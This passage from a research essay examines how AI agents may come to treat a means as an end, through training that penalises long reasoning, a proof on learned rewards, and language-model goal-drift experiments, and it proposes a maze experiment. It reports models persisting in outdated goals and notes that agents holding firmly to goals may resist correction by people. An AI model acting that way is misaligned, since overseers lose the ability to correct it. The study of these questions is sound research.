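Developers can address this during training by allowing long deliberation from the start and including cases where the means is useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that seeks keys behaves almost like one that seeks chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the key-seeking agent makes long detours and opens chests late, which training can correct. More training may also help. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that systems will first become good at pursuing proxies, because this requires fewer parts of the system to work together, and may later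 come to pursue the real goal.

A capable agent may also notice after training that a value is out of date. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the story of a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. When he realises his mistake, he heads for another door because he still wants to get into the building. An agent that still has its original goal has a reason to check its stored values in the same way, since pursuing a means that no longer serves the goal wastes effort. It can make this check only if training gave it the original goal in the first place.

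### Training may reward short reasoning

Computing may be scarce for an AI agent even when the data centre has plenty, because developers often train models to reach answers in fewer steps. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this training penalises computing time, which favours proxies.

Suppose an agent needs 200 tokens of reasoning to check whether more money would help with its task, and training deducts 0.0001 points per token, or 0.02 points for the whole check. The agent loses 1 point if it gathers money that is useless for the task. If money is useless in one training task out of 1,000, checking prevents an average loss of only 0.001 points, so the agent will learn to skip it. If money is useless in one task out of 20, checking prevents an average loss of 0.05 points and is worth the tokens.

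Whether an agent learns to check that a means will work depends on how heavily training penalises length and how often the means fails in training. The developer controls both, and the market price of tokens is irrelevant. Rare failures are difficult to handle because the agent learns to skip the check and then encounters the failure in the real world, where it may be much more serious than anything in training.

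Short reasoning can still include a check of whether an agent's current aim still makes sense. Kool and colleagues observe that someone can develop a habit of looking at the traffic reports before leaving work, which then helps them plan a route. An agent could likewise learn to check its aim briefly and automatically, but training would have to reward the check often enough for it to persist.

### Deliberation may leave the goal alone

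An agent can think for a long time about how to reach a goal without considering whether the goal is worth pursuing. AlphaZero's search covers millions of positions but does not evaluate whether winning is worthwhile. In the forum discussion *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant argues that there needn't be "a single dial of consequentialism", so a system might look ahead explicitly in chess and much less elsewhere. Another expects that a system general enough to do research would come closer to planning in every domain.

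More reasoning doesn't reliably make language models attend to underlying values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models generalise from the deeper values behind people's preferences or from superficial features. The models followed the deeper value only 30 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent when they reasoned step by step. An explicit instruction to look for the deeper value raised the figure to 33 per cent. The benchmark tests how models interpret other people's values, so it's indirect evidence about how they would treat their own.

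A goal that an agent never re-examines can do harm even if it is only slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves this for a simple world with a waiting state, a means and an end. The agent must go through the means to reach the end, and incurs a penalty of 1 for doing so. The end earns a large reward, but the agent must then wait a long time before trying again.

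Suppose the end is worth 100 points and each wait lasts about 100 steps. An agent that keeps going round earns about 99 points every 102 steps, or nearly 1 point a step. If the developer mistakenly gives 5 points for the means, staying there forever appears to earn 5 points a step, compared with only about 1 for going round. An agent that plans perfectly will stay, and its true score will be −1 a step, the worst possible.

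Such mistakes can arise when an AI system learns from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues show that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can confuse means with ends like this. More computation at decision time doesn't help, because the agent is correctly pursuing the mistaken goal it learned.

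Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of intrinsification in language models. They gave agents a simulated investment fund and a final goal, such as reducing emissions. They told each agent to pursue a different goal first, such as profit, as a step towards the final one. When the fund reached a set size, the agent had to notice, return to its final goal and sell the stocks that didn't fit it. All four models strayed further from the final goal after pursuing the temporary one for longer.

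Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, this time with profit as the final goal. Most returned to it fairly well. The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had spent 32 steps on the temporary goal and had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 consistently made a full return to the profit goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

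Menon and colleagues also compared models with and without extended reasoning. When they changed the goal in the instructions halfway through, the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the old goal, while the reasoning version switched to the new one. But both versions had trouble dropping a temporary goal when they had to recognise for themselves that it was time to do so.

These agents received their goals as text, and the record of their earlier actions remained in their context. Arike and colleagues found signs that models drift partly by continuing patterns in that record. The experiments therefore show how an agent can keep pursuing a means after its purpose has ended within a single task, but they can't show that training has made that means a lasting value.

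An agent that often re-examines its goals isn't necessarily safer. It might discard an outdated desire for money, but also a restriction that its developers wanted it to keep. Menon and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that agents that hold firmly to their goals may resist correction by people.

### An experiment that could decide

Outcome devaluation suggests a direct test. Researchers could train matched agents in the maze with keys and chests, giving some a small search budget for each move and others a large one. After training, they would open all the chests permanently, so keys no longer had any use, and count how many keys each agent still went out of its way to collect. They would test each agent twice, once with each budget.

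Crossing the two budgets separates explanations that otherwise look alike:

| Budget in training | Budget in the test | If computing in the test decides | If computing in training decides | If neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | keeps collecting | keeps collecting | keeps collecting |
| Small | Large | stops | keeps collecting | keeps collecting |
| Large | Small | keeps collecting | stops | keeps collecting |
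| Large | Large | stops | stops | keeps collecting |

Collecting a key would have to take time or lose the agent points, since otherwise an agent has no reason to leave a useless key. The agents must also know that the chests will stay open, because an agent that expects them to lock again would have good reason to keep a few keys. The researchers could check this by using each agent's model of the maze to predict what happens when the agent reaches a chest without a key. They would also have to stop all learning during the test, as psychologists do by withholding food.

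Blocking the usual paths to the keys would show whether an agent had stored actions or values. An agent with a habit of walking down certain corridors would get stuck, while an agent that valued keys would find another route. Researchers could also train other agents with a penalty for each step of search, to test whether pressure to decide quickly makes the means harder to give up.

No published study appears to have done this. In the original experiment with keys and chests, an agent learned to value a means, but its computing stayed the same. Menon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't, but they supplied the goals in the instructions. A small version should be feasible, since simple game-playing agents like Jones's Hex players take little computing to train. But a maze agent has very little to reflect on, so researchers would have to repeat the test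 with language models that have learned to value a means over many varied tasks and can reason about why they are pursuing it.
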